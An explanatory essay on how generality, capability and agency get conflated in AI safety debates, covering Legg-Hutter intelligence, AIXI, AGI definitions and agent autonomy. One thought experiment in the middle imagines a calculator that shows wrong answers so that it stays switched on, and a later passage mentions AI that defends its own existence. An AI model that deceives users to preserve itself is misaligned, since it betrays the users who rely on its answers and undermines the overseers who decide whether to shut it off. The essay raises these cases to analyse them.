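# Generality, capability and agency in AI safety arguments, and how they are confused

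## What generality, capability and agency mean

Many arguments in AI safety, the study of how AI systems might cause serious harm and how people can prevent it, rest on three properties: generality, capability and agency. Generality is the range of different tasks a system can do competently. Capability is how well it does a task when it makes full use of its abilities. A system has agency when it chooses actions because of their expected effect on a goal, usually over many steps. A system can have a lot of one property and very little of the others, but people confuse them in everyday discussion of AI and in a fair amount of expert discussion.

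A typical confusion arises from the remark "this system is only narrow AI, so there is nothing to worry about". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines narrow AI in its glossary as a system designed for one specific task or a few very similar ones. The term therefore describes the system's generality, but listeners tend to infer that the system is also weak or has no goals. Neither follows from its being narrow. The chess program Stockfish plays only chess, yet it beats every human and chooses each move by how it affects its chances of winning. Stockfish is harmless because chess moves don't hurt anyone.

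### Generality and capability

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) separates breadth from depth to grade progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. It grades depth by comparison with adults who have the relevant skill. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of those adults, an "expert" one the 90th, an "exceptional" one the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. An "emerging" system, the level below these, is about as good as an unskilled person or a little better. Breadth is the range of tasks on which a system reaches whatever level the grader has chosen.

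A system's capability at a task t is its performance on that task, p(t). Its generality is the size of the set of tasks for which p(t) ≥ θ, where θ is the minimum performance required. Raising θ can shrink that set but never enlarge it, so the claim that a system is general is incomplete without a value for θ. Morris and colleagues judged that in September 2023 the leading chatbots were competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging, a lower level, at most other tasks, including mathematics. The same chatbots were therefore broad at the lower bar and rather narrow at the higher one.

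Ordinary usage blurs the distinction between generality and capability. The International AI Safety Report's glossary uses "capabilities" for both the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them, so "a more capable model" may be one that can do more tasks, one that does them better, or both.

Researchers usually measure capability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark's usefulness depends on its construct validity, the degree to which the score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, reviewed 1,304 papers on benchmarks for AI agents and found none that met all their criteria for government use, which include realistic tasks and the reporting of cost and fairness. Those criteria are demanding, but the underlying problem is general,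 because artificial test questions can contain regularities that inflate a score without any matching skill. Results can also understate ability. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as expert, but thought it might be only competent in practice, because most people find it hard to write prompts that get its best results. Since capability refers to the best a system can do, a poor result from an unskilled user is weak evidence that the system lacks the ability.

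Generality is harder to measure. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) borrows from the tests that psychologists use on people. It splits cognition into ten domains, such as mathematics, reading and writing, visual processing and long-term memory storage. Each counts for 10% of the total, so excelling in one domain can add only ten points. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, though newer models have come out since. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and remember it.

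A system's individual scores in the ten domains are more informative than its total. A system that scores 50% in every domain gets the same total as one that scores 100% in five domains and zero in the other five, though their abilities are very different. Planning is tested as part of reasoning, but the score doesn't measure whether a system acts on its plans.

Researchers also have not agreed on a set of tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, criticizes the DeepMind framework for listing criteria for future benchmarks without supplying a benchmark that anyone could run. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind levels, proposes a new taxonomy of cognition, arguing that existing tests miss parts of it and lack solid comparisons with human performance.

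### Models, scaffolds and action spaces

Agency is hard to discuss without a few technical terms, because it depends on more than the part of an AI system that does the "thinking".

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs. Most models today learn from examples, by adjusting a huge number of internal connection strengths called weights, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out. To build a language model, developers first train it to predict text across an enormous collection of documents. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage but has not been trained to follow instructions or complete tasks. Developers then train it further, often with reinforcement learning, in which they reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't, so that the model produces more of what they want. The reward may come from human judgements, or from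 an automatic check that a proof is correct or a piece of code runs.

A model by itself only produces outputs, and people use it inside a larger system. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that joins several models, such as GPT-5, to a chat window, web access and other software. A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. In a simple scaffold, the software sends the model a task and a list of available commands, the model writes a command, and the software runs it and sends back the result. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished.

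The scaffold largely determines the system's action space, the set of things it can do to the world outside it. Stockfish's action space is the legal moves in a position. A language model with a command line can run any command the computer will execute. Action space differs from domain, the subject matter a system has learned to handle. A model may know a great deal of chemistry but be able to act on the world only by printing text for somebody to read.

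### Agency and autonomy

"Agent" has no standard definition, as *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) documents at length. People apply the word to systems that call a tool, systems that pursue an objective over many steps and systems that adapt their behaviour over time. Companies that sell agents also define the word differently. OpenAI emphasises doing tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasises the model's control over its own process and its use of tools. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's well-known textbook definition is more permissive, counting anything that perceives its environment and acts on it as an agent, including a thermostat.

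The definition at the top of this section is stricter because it depends on why the system acts. A chess program drops a move once its search shows that the move loses, so expected consequences affect its choice. They play no part in what a thermostat does, so it will keep signalling a disconnected boiler to turn on.

Measuring this is awkward. Take a common score for robots that have to find their way to a target, which Lassiter and Bent include in their survey:

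SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of test runs, Sᵢ is 1 if the robot reached the target on run i and 0 otherwise, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route and pᵢ is the length of the route the robot took. A robot that reaches the target after travelling twice the necessary distance gets 0.5 for that run. Other metrics in the survey count how often a system repeats itself without progress, or measure how closely it keeps to a reference plan. All of these metrics measure how well a system acts, so they mix agency with capability. A robot that consistently pursued its target but had poor vision would score badly. Separating the two requires a measure of goal-directedness, the degree to which a system uses the abilities it has towards a given goal.

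Autonomy is a separate property: how far a system acts without human instruction or approval. It depends on the deployment as well as the model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It describes how a developer could set the same agent, with the same model and tools, at any of the five levels. It also gives the hypothetical example of an agent that can call only a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching, and describes it as low in agency and high in autonomy. (The paper counts access to tools as part of agency. In the terms used here, that agent has a small action space.) An agent with many tools that stops to ask its user for feedback is high in agency and low in autonomy.

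Usage data also suggest that autonomy doesn't simply follow capability. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how long Claude Code, the company's programming agent, works before it stops or a user interrupts it. The typical stretch was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth, whereas it should have jumped when new models came out if autonomy simply followed capability. New users let the agent run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. Anthropic concedes that length of work is a crude proxy for autonomy, and the longest stretches shortened somewhat after mid-January while the user base was doubling.

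### The four dimensions of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) has the best-developed scheme for describing agents, which grades them from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions. In the paper, the "principal" is the person or people who direct the system, and a "mediated" environment is one that the system can affect only through human intermediaries.

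| Level | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Observes only | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | One automated task, the rest under direct oversight | Constrained impact in a simulation | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | A range of tasks, with the principal ready to take over | Constrained impact in a mediated environment, or intermediate impact in a simulation | One goal, through a more complex sequence of actions | Closely related tasks, such as board games |
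| 3 | Most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions | Constrained physical impact, intermediate mediated impact, or comprehensive impact in a simulation | Breaks a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Several domains that need different cognitive abilities |
| 4 | All tasks, in certain circumstances | Intermediate physical impact, or comprehensive mediated impact | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard | The majority of human cognitive domains |
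| 5 | All tasks, with no oversight | Comprehensive physical impact | Also generates its own goals and interprets vague ones | Every human cognitive task |

The scheme's generality and autonomy correspond directly to the properties of the same names. The other two each mix more than one property. Efficacy combines what a system can bring about in an environment with how consequential that environment is, so it covers action space, deployment and some capability. Goal complexity is the scheme's closest match to agency, but it grades how complicated a goal the system can handle, which depends partly on skill.

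The mixing shows up when Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade real systems. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, gets autonomy 3, efficacy 1, goal complexity 2 and generality 1. ChatGPT-3.5 without tools gets 2, 2, 3 and 3 on the same scales. ChatGPT therefore outranks AlphaGo on goal complexity, although AlphaGo chooses every move for its effect on winning and a chatbot that answers one message at a time does much less of this. The grades barely reflect that AlphaGo plays Go better than almost any human, so a Go program that lost to beginners could have nearly the same profile.

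The scheme is still a useful tool for regulators, who need to know what a deployed system might do. A dimension such as efficacy helps them because it includes the system's surroundings. A Waymo self-driving car scores only 2 for generality but 4 on everything else, which is roughly what a road-safety authority would want to know. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also stress that one underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and environment. But working out which property an argument relies on requires treating capability separately.

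### Eight combinations

If each of the three properties is either high or low, there are eight kinds of system.

| Generality | Capability | Agency | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | A spam filter that blocks a fixed list of words |
| Low | High | Low | A pocket calculator |
| Low | Low | High | A beginner's chess program that looks two moves ahead |
| Low | High | High | Stockfish |
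| High | Low | Low | A small chatbot that answers any question, often wrongly |
| High | High | Low | A leading language model that answers one question at a time |
| High | Low | High | The small chatbot in a scaffold, going in circles as it tries to book a trip |
| High | High | High | The leading model in a scaffold, working for hours on a software project |

The last four rows contain only two models, and the scaffold accounts for the difference in agency.

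Generality, capability and agency all come in degrees, and most real systems fall somewhere in the middle, so "high" and "low" are simplifications. A self-driving car plans routes, avoids obstacles and follows traffic rules, which can be counted as many tasks or as one. A chatbot that plans a long answer before writing it has a little more agency than one that does not. So asking how much a system chooses its actions for their effects, and over how many steps, is often more useful than asking whether it is an agent.

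### Changing one property at a time

The table suggests a way to find out which of the three properties a safety claim depends on. A reader can start with a system for which the claim is true, change one property while holding the other two fixed, and see whether the claim still holds. If it doesn't, it depends on the property that changed. This thought experiment cannot show whether a given combination of properties is practical to build, or whether developers who raise one property will leave the others alone.

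A pocket calculator is a simple first example. It does only arithmetic, but does it faster and more accurately than any person. It makes no choices, because the keys pressed determine the answer. Someone might claim that it will never work against its user.

A calculator has no reason to return a wrong answer on purpose. That remains true if it becomes more capable and can multiply thousand-digit numbers instantly. It also remains true if the calculator keeps its original speed but becomes more general, answering typed questions on any subject, one at a time, as reliably as it adds. But this generality makes a similar claim doubtful, that nobody could do serious harm with the calculator, because it would now explain how to make a nerve agent as readily as it would explain long division. The first claim depends on whether the calculator has a reason to mislead its user, and the second on what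 a user could do with its answers.

Finally, return it to arithmetic and raise its agency. Give it the goal of staying switched on, let it choose which digits to display for their effect on that goal, and suppose it has learned that a wrong last digit makes people run the sum again. The original claim fails. Nothing about the calculator's arithmetic got better, and it now has a use for wrong answers. (Strictly, it has also picked up a scrap of knowledge about people, so its generality moved a little. The properties don't always come apart cleanly.)

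The damage is still slight, because the calculator can only display digits. But if an ordinary calculator with no agency controlled a hospital drug pump that nobody checked, a stuck key could kill a patient. Action space and autonomy therefore also have to stay fixed while one of the three properties changes.

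## Definitions of intelligence that combine the three properties

Changing generality, capability and agency one at a time, as in the calculator example, requires words that distinguish them, and "intelligence" often doesn't. Several well-known definitions combine two or all three properties into a single quantity, so calling one system more intelligent than another can leave open whether it handles more tasks, handles them better or is better at pursuing goals. One of these definitions is an equation, which makes it easier to see how it includes each property.

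### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence for any machine, however unlike a human. They started from ten definitions of human intelligence, most of them by psychologists, and found that these shared the idea of an individual that interacts with an environment, succeeds or fails there at some objective, and has to adapt to situations it could not have foreseen. They summarise intelligence as measuring "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

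The definition therefore included goals before it included any mathematics. Some psychologists had defined intelligence without mentioning goals. Lewis Terman called it the ability to carry on abstract thinking, which Legg and Hutter thought only moved the problem to defining abstract thinking. V. A. C. Henmon defined it as the capacity for knowledge together with the knowledge possessed, and Legg and Hutter asked whether a library would then count as intelligent.

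In the formal version, an agent (written π) and an environment (μ) take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can. Since each environment has its own rules for paying out reward, this can mean winning a game in one environment and solving a puzzle in another. The agent's universal intelligence is

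Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in a set E

E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen reference computer. A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long random string has high complexity. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum.

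Legg and Hutter chose this weighting because there are infinitely many environments, which can't all count equally, and because it favours agents that follow Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

The sum accounts for generality, because an agent adds to its score in every environment where it earns reward. V accounts for capability, because it is the amount of reward the agent earns in each environment. Goal pursuit is part of the definition because the score is made up of rewards.

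Legg and Hutter's formula measures only the reward an agent receives, not whether it chooses its actions because of their expected effects, which is what agency means here. An agent that acts at random gets a small score, since some environments give reward whatever the agent does. A gigantic table of precomputed answers could score very highly, and Legg and Hutter accept that it would then be intelligent, because their definition doesn't depend on how an agent works inside.

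Planning does raise the score, though. In one of their toy environments, an agent at the foot of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none. On the turn after climbing, it slides down and earns sixteen times what resting would have earned on that turn. An agent that looks only at the next reward stays at the bottom, apart from an occasional random move, while one that looks two rewards ahead climbs and scores higher.

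### Three environments

Suppose there are only three environments: a guessing game, in which the agent earns reward by naming the next symbol in a sequence, a maze and a card game. Their shortest descriptions take one, two and three bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. (Real descriptions would be far longer.)

| Agent | Guessing game (weight 1/2) | Maze (1/4) | Card game (1/8) | Universal intelligence |
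|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Generalist | 4/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 × 7/8 = 1/2 |

The specialist and the generalist get the same score, just as very different systems can get the same total on the AGI scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. If the card game stood for something dangerous, we would first need to know whether a system could play it, and a score of 0.5 doesn't show that.

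The score also depends on which game a specialist has mastered. Perfect play in the card game alone scores 0.125, the same as earning 1/7 everywhere. Legg and Hutter make a similar point about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Its universal intelligence is very low, because chess takes many bits to describe and Deep Blue can do nothing else. They rank it below a crude learning program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. If chess took 1,000 bits to describe, flawless chess would add about 10^(−301) to the total.

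*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects to this emphasis on simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. The paper also objects that the weights depend on the reference computer. A different computer might describe the card game in one bit and the guessing game in three, which would lower the specialist's score to 0.125 and leave the generalist's at 0.5. Legg and Hutter concede this dependence, but expect the choice among simple reference computers to matter little when the agents are highly intelligent.

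Nobody can calculate a score exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Legg and Hutter proposed estimating the score by testing an agent in a large random sample of environments, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) later addressed the problem.

### Prediction without action

Now consider a system that only predicts. It can perfectly forecast what comes next from the record of any of the three games, including the reward each possible move would bring, but it doesn't use those forecasts to choose moves. If testers treat its forecasts as its actions, it earns 1 in the guessing game, where forecasting is the whole task. Its outputs aren't sensible moves in the maze or the card game, so suppose they earn nothing there. It scores 0.5, the same as the specialist, although it can predict all three games and the specialist may be able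 to predict only one.

Legg and Hutter allowed that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but argued that its intelligence would be "unobservable" and of no practical consequence. That seems too strong for a predictor, since anyone can check its forecasts and act on them. They make a better argument elsewhere, that success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator". This is true of success, but whether it is also true of intelligence depends on how we choose to use the word.

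The theory behind their measure works without that choice. It grew out of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. A Solomonoff predictor starts with every computable hypothesis about where its data come from and gives each one a weight according to its simplicity. The probability that it assigns to a sequence of observations x₁…xₙ is then

ξ(x₁…xₙ) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x₁…xₙ)

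where μ(x₁…xₙ) is the probability that hypothesis μ gives to the sequence. Take three hypotheses about a string of digits: it is all zeros (weight 1/2), it alternates between 0 and 1 (weight 1/4), or it repeats 0, 0, 1 (weight 1/8). Once the predictor has seen 0, 0, it can discard the alternating pattern. "All zeros" has four times the weight of "0, 0, 1", so the predictor gives an 80% chance to another zero. If a 1 turns up instead, only "0, 0, 1" is left, and the predictor is certain of every digit from then on.

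Solomonoff induction never chooses an output for its effect, yet it is as general as a predictor can be. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls it a universal, though incomputable, solution to all passive prediction problems, meaning those in which the system's output doesn't influence what happens next.

Hutter's *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments* describes two steps from this predictor to an agent. In the first, the system can act, and its loss depends on both its action and what happens, but its actions don't affect what happens, as in betting on the weather. It doesn't need to plan, and the best policy is to take the best bet each time. In the second, its actions affect what happens next. It then needs predictions that are conditional on its own actions, and it needs to look ahead, because a move that incurs a larger loss now may lead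 to a better position later.

The resulting agent is AIXI. Hutter writes its rule in terms of losses to minimize, which is equivalent to maximizing rewards:

aₜ = arg max over aₜ of Σ over xₜ … max over aₘ of Σ over xₘ of (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(x₁…xₘ | a₁…aₘ)

Here a is an action, x is what the agent observes after it, r is the reward that comes with the observation and m is the last turn. For each available action, AIXI considers every future that could follow, weights each one by its probability under ξ and assumes that it will keep choosing the best action later. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, so no agent can have a higher universal intelligence.

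Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes AIXI as Solomonoff's theory combined with sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing a series of actions. AIXI's knowledge of the world is in the mixture ξ, which it builds in the same way as the Solomonoff predictor. The reward and the maximization over actions make it an agent. Without them, it could still predict the consequences of any action proposed to it.

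So agency is separable from generality and predictive skill in the theory that gave rise to the combined measure. But neither ideal can be built, because both would need infinite computation, and agency may be harder to separate from the other two properties in a real system trained to predict.

Legg and Hutter themselves lay the theory out as a grid, with a test of intelligence beside each ideal system.

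| World | Ideal system | Related test |
|---|---|---|
| Passive: outputs don't affect it | Solomonoff induction | C-Test |
| Active: outputs affect it | AIXI | Universal intelligence |

José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test consists of sequence puzzles graded by computed complexity, such as "a, d, g, j", where the answer is m. Legg and Hutter's main criticism is that it leaves out interaction. But they also thought that no other formal definition of intelligence had produced a usable test by 2007, and people had taken the C-Test with sensible results.

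### Four verbal definitions

Verbal definitions also combine the properties. The influential AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky defined intelligence in 2008 as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* calls machines intelligent to the extent that one can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. Hendrycks and colleagues, in wording taken from the 2014 book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "superintelligence", say that superintelligence greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...".

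| Definition | Generality | Capability | Agency | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | "Cross-domain" | Amount of optimization | "Optimization" | Resources used ("efficient") |
| Russell | Not required | How well actions achieve the objectives | Having objectives and acting on them | |
| Bostrom | Virtually all domains of interest | Far above human | Not required | |
| OpenAI Charter | Most economically valuable work | Above human | Not stated | High autonomy, economic value |

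Yudkowsky uses "optimization" to mean steering the world toward outcomes that rank high in some set of preferences, and he measures it by how small a set of top-ranked outcomes the system can reliably reach. If there are 1,024 possible outcomes and a system reliably gets one of the best four, it has narrowed the possibilities by a factor of 256, or 8 bits. A system that steers nothing therefore has no intelligence in this sense, however much it knows. "Efficient" means that the definition also takes into account the resources used, which Legg and Hutter deliberately left out of theirs. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

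Russell's definition does not require breadth, so Stockfish qualifies as highly intelligent. Applying the definition also means identifying the system's objective, which is easy for a chess program and much harder for a chatbot.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not require agency. A system that answered every question better than any human but did nothing else could be a superintelligence. An argument that starts from superintelligence in this sense and concludes that a machine will pursue its own goals needs a further premise about how it comes to have goals. The need for this premise is one source of the dispute over the word in arguments about existential risk.

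The Charter's definition is unusual in including autonomy. A system that did most jobs better than people, but whose owners insisted on approving each step, would arguably not be AGI. It could become AGI when the owners stopped checking, without any change to the model. Morris and colleagues similarly object that a definition based on economic value seems to require deployment, even though a system able to do valuable work might go unused for legal or ethical reasons. They add that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value.

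How much money a product makes is a poor guide to its generality, capability or agency. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone generates billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. They also cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had defined AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, a definition that includes none of the three properties.

### Definitions that keep the properties apart

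François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) separates intelligence from skill. It defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks were from the old ones. Skill is the result of this process. A developer can make a system highly skilled at almost any task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or practice, so a high score alone is no evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense.

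An example from Legg and Hutter illustrates Chollet's definition. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers had reworked it. They were about equally skilled at ordinary chess, but only Kasparov could readily acquire the new skill. In the terms used here, Chollet's definition is about how fast capability can grow, with generality covered by the range of tasks. Goals matter only for scoring the tasks. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it accounts for the whole intuitive notion.

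The DeepMind levels classify systems by performance and breadth, with a separate scale for autonomy. A higher level of AGI makes new ways of working with a system possible, up to fully autonomous operation, but doesn't determine which of them people use, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Morris and colleagues also recommend focusing on potential instead of deployment, so a system that could do the work counts even if nobody uses it for that work.

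However, the breadth axis has just two settings, "narrow" and "general", which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticize. The grid also has no axis for agency, so a chatbot and an agent built on the same model could fall in the same cell.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they leave goals out of the definition. They give separate names to other kinds of AI that might matter strategically and could arrive before or after AGI. One of these is "self-sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence. A system could therefore score 100% on their AGI measure without being self-sustaining, or become self-sustaining with a much lower score.

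*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. Its list of cognitive faculties includes "executive functions" such as planning, which make goal-directed behaviour possible. It classifies a system's willingness to take risks, its values and its usual ways of solving problems as propensities, which need their own tests. Agency doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it requires both the ability to plan and some tendency to use it.

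*Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2024) uses "superhuman general-purpose AI" instead of "AGI" because generality and capability are distinct. The essay also lists agency as a separate ability, in which the language models of early 2024 fell well short of humans. Aguirre gave a 5% chance that scaling alone would bring agency to a high human level, and a 90% chance that this would require combining scaling with other known techniques. These figures are one person's guesses, but they reflect a view of agency as something developers would add to a general and capable model, much as AIXI adds action to prediction.

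### The case for a combined definition

Legg and Hutter wanted a single scale that could rank any two agents, from one that acts at random up to AIXI. Separate measures of generality, capability and agency can't do this without a rule for trading one off against another, which the Legg-Hutter formula provides. The formula is also hard to game in principle. Legg and Hutter point out that if mathematicians had defined randomness as passing some fixed list of tests, somebody could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. A definition of intelligence tied to particular benchmarks has the same weakness. They think researchers should define the ideal first and accept that every practical test falls short of it.

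A single scale suits some questions well. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Legg and Hutter, ask how AI might develop beyond human level. They picture a continuum of machine intelligence with the theory of universal AI at its far end, and informally describe artificial superintelligence as a system more intelligent and cognitively capable than large organizations of humans. Which ability comes first may not matter much when asking how far progress could go.

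Combining the properties would also do little harm if they always went together. Many human abilities do. People's scores on different mental tests are positively correlated, so a good result on one test is evidence about the others. Psychologists summarize this pattern with a single number, the g factor. There is less reason to expect the same of machines. Legg and Hutter themselves note that a program could be a bundle of special routines for IQ questions, get a respectable IQ score and be next to useless at anything else. Aguirre thinks that strengthening one ability often strengthens others, but even if so, agency could still lag far behind.

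A combined score is therefore most useful for comparing systems with similar strengths and weaknesses, and less useful for comparing a protein-folding program with a chatbot.

### The missing agreement on AGI

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that AGI has no agreed definition because people disagree about values. It treats intelligence as a "thick" concept, which both describes and evaluates, as "health" does, so defining it partly means deciding which behaviour is desirable. OpenAI's definition implies that economically valuable work matters more than other work. Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks, which places the mental above the physical, whereas Steve Wozniak's "coffee test" requires a machine to go into an ordinary American home and make coffee.

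Better evidence about AI systems will not by itself settle whether they are AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* tries to show this by testing one claim against several families of definitions, namely that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. A definition based purely on task performance supported the claim, but definitions based on levels of capability, psychological tests and learning efficiency did not. Under the economic definition, the claim could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing workers. This is an illustration more than an experiment, since a single author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025.

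Morris and colleagues place several rival definitions of AGI at different levels of their own ladder. The claim that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI matches their "emerging" level, Legg's early description of a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do matches "competent", and OpenAI's threshold matches "exceptional". In the notation of the previous section, these definitions differ mainly in θ, the minimum performance required. Chollet's definition does not fit on the ladder because it measures how efficiently a system learns, while the ladder measures how well a system performs.

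Suppose a system answers questions in every academic subject better than any expert, but handles one question at a time, remembers nothing afterwards and does nothing without a person's approval. By Bostrom's definition it is arguably a superintelligence. It can score at most 90% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, where long-term memory storage counts for 10%, so it falls short of AGI. It also fails OpenAI's definition because it isn't highly autonomous. Chollet's definition can't be applied until someone measures how efficiently the system learns new skills. People using these definitions could agree on every fact about the system and still disagree about whether it was AGI. Someone worried about what it might do could start from those facts without settling that question.

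## Weak and strong, narrow and general, tool and agent

People also describe AI systems as weak or strong, narrow or general, and tools or agents. Originally, weak and strong AI differed in whether a computer could have a mind, narrow and general AI in the range of tasks a system could do, and tools and agents in whether a system acts on its own conclusions. Writers now treat "weak", "narrow" and "tool" as near-synonyms, so they can show that a system is one of these and then argue as if they had shown it is another.

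### Searle on weak and strong AI

The philosopher John Searle, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), used "weak" and "strong" for two claims about computers, not for two kinds of computer. Weak AI was the claim that a computer is "a very powerful tool" for studying the mind, because it lets researchers test hypotheses more precisely. Strong AI was the claim that a computer with the right program would have a mind and literally understand things. Searle had no objection to weak AI but argued against strong AI.

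His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A person asked whether the man ate the hamburger will say no, although the story never mentions it. Schank's program could do the same, and supporters of strong AI said that it understood the story.

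Searle imagined being locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for matching some symbols to others. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to pass symbols back. He doesn't know that the incoming symbols are questions about a story, or that the ones he returns are answers as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

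Critics at Berkeley replied that the man is one part of a system that includes the rules and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head and still not understand a word. Philosophers still disagree about this, but the quality of the room's answers is not in dispute. A system can therefore be "weak" in Searle's sense and outperform everybody. Searle says an adding machine understands nothing, for example, yet it is better at sums than most people. A machine with a real mind could also be bad at nearly everything.

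### How "weak" came to mean "narrow"

The futurist Ray Kurzweil paired the words differently in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. According to Proulx's (2007) summary of a response by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, Kurzweil contrasted narrow AI with strong AI, by which he meant AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. "Narrow" describes an AI's range, while Searle had used "strong" to make a claim about minds. Readers who knew weak AI as the opposite of strong AI could easily conclude that weak and narrow AI were the same thing. Goertzel preferred the term "artificial general intelligence", partly because it kept his subject separate from Searle's.

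"Narrow" originally described a system's range, not its strength. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), applied it to programs that show intelligence in one specialized area, such as chess or medical diagnosis, and called some of them "extremely successful at what they do". But they wrote that an AGI would not only handle a wide range of tasks but also control itself autonomously and have its own thoughts, worries and feelings. Readers who accepted this description would expect a narrow system to lack autonomy and feelings as well as range. Pennachin and Goertzel encouraged this association by calling SOAR, a program for modelling human thought, "a disembodied problem-solving tool" without real autonomy. Wang and Goertzel, introducing a later book, left out the feelings and described AGI as a general-purpose capability that could extend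 to fundamentally new areas.

A narrow system could also seem unimpressive. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), a Stanford University student project about predictions of runaway AI progress, discussed IBM's question-answering system Watson under the heading "a one-trick pony". It argued that progress in narrow AI has little connection with progress towards AGI. In February 2011, Watson beat two of the greatest champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The win did little to refute the project's claim, which was about generality, but it showed that Watson was more capable than the heading makes it sound.

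By July 2022, Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* gave "weak AI" and "narrow AI" as two names for "any program that is designed to solve exactly one problem". It also said that some academic sources reserved "strong AI" for programs with sentience or consciousness. A chess program that no human can beat is weak AI by Wikipedia's definition, though in ordinary English "weak" suggests that it plays badly.

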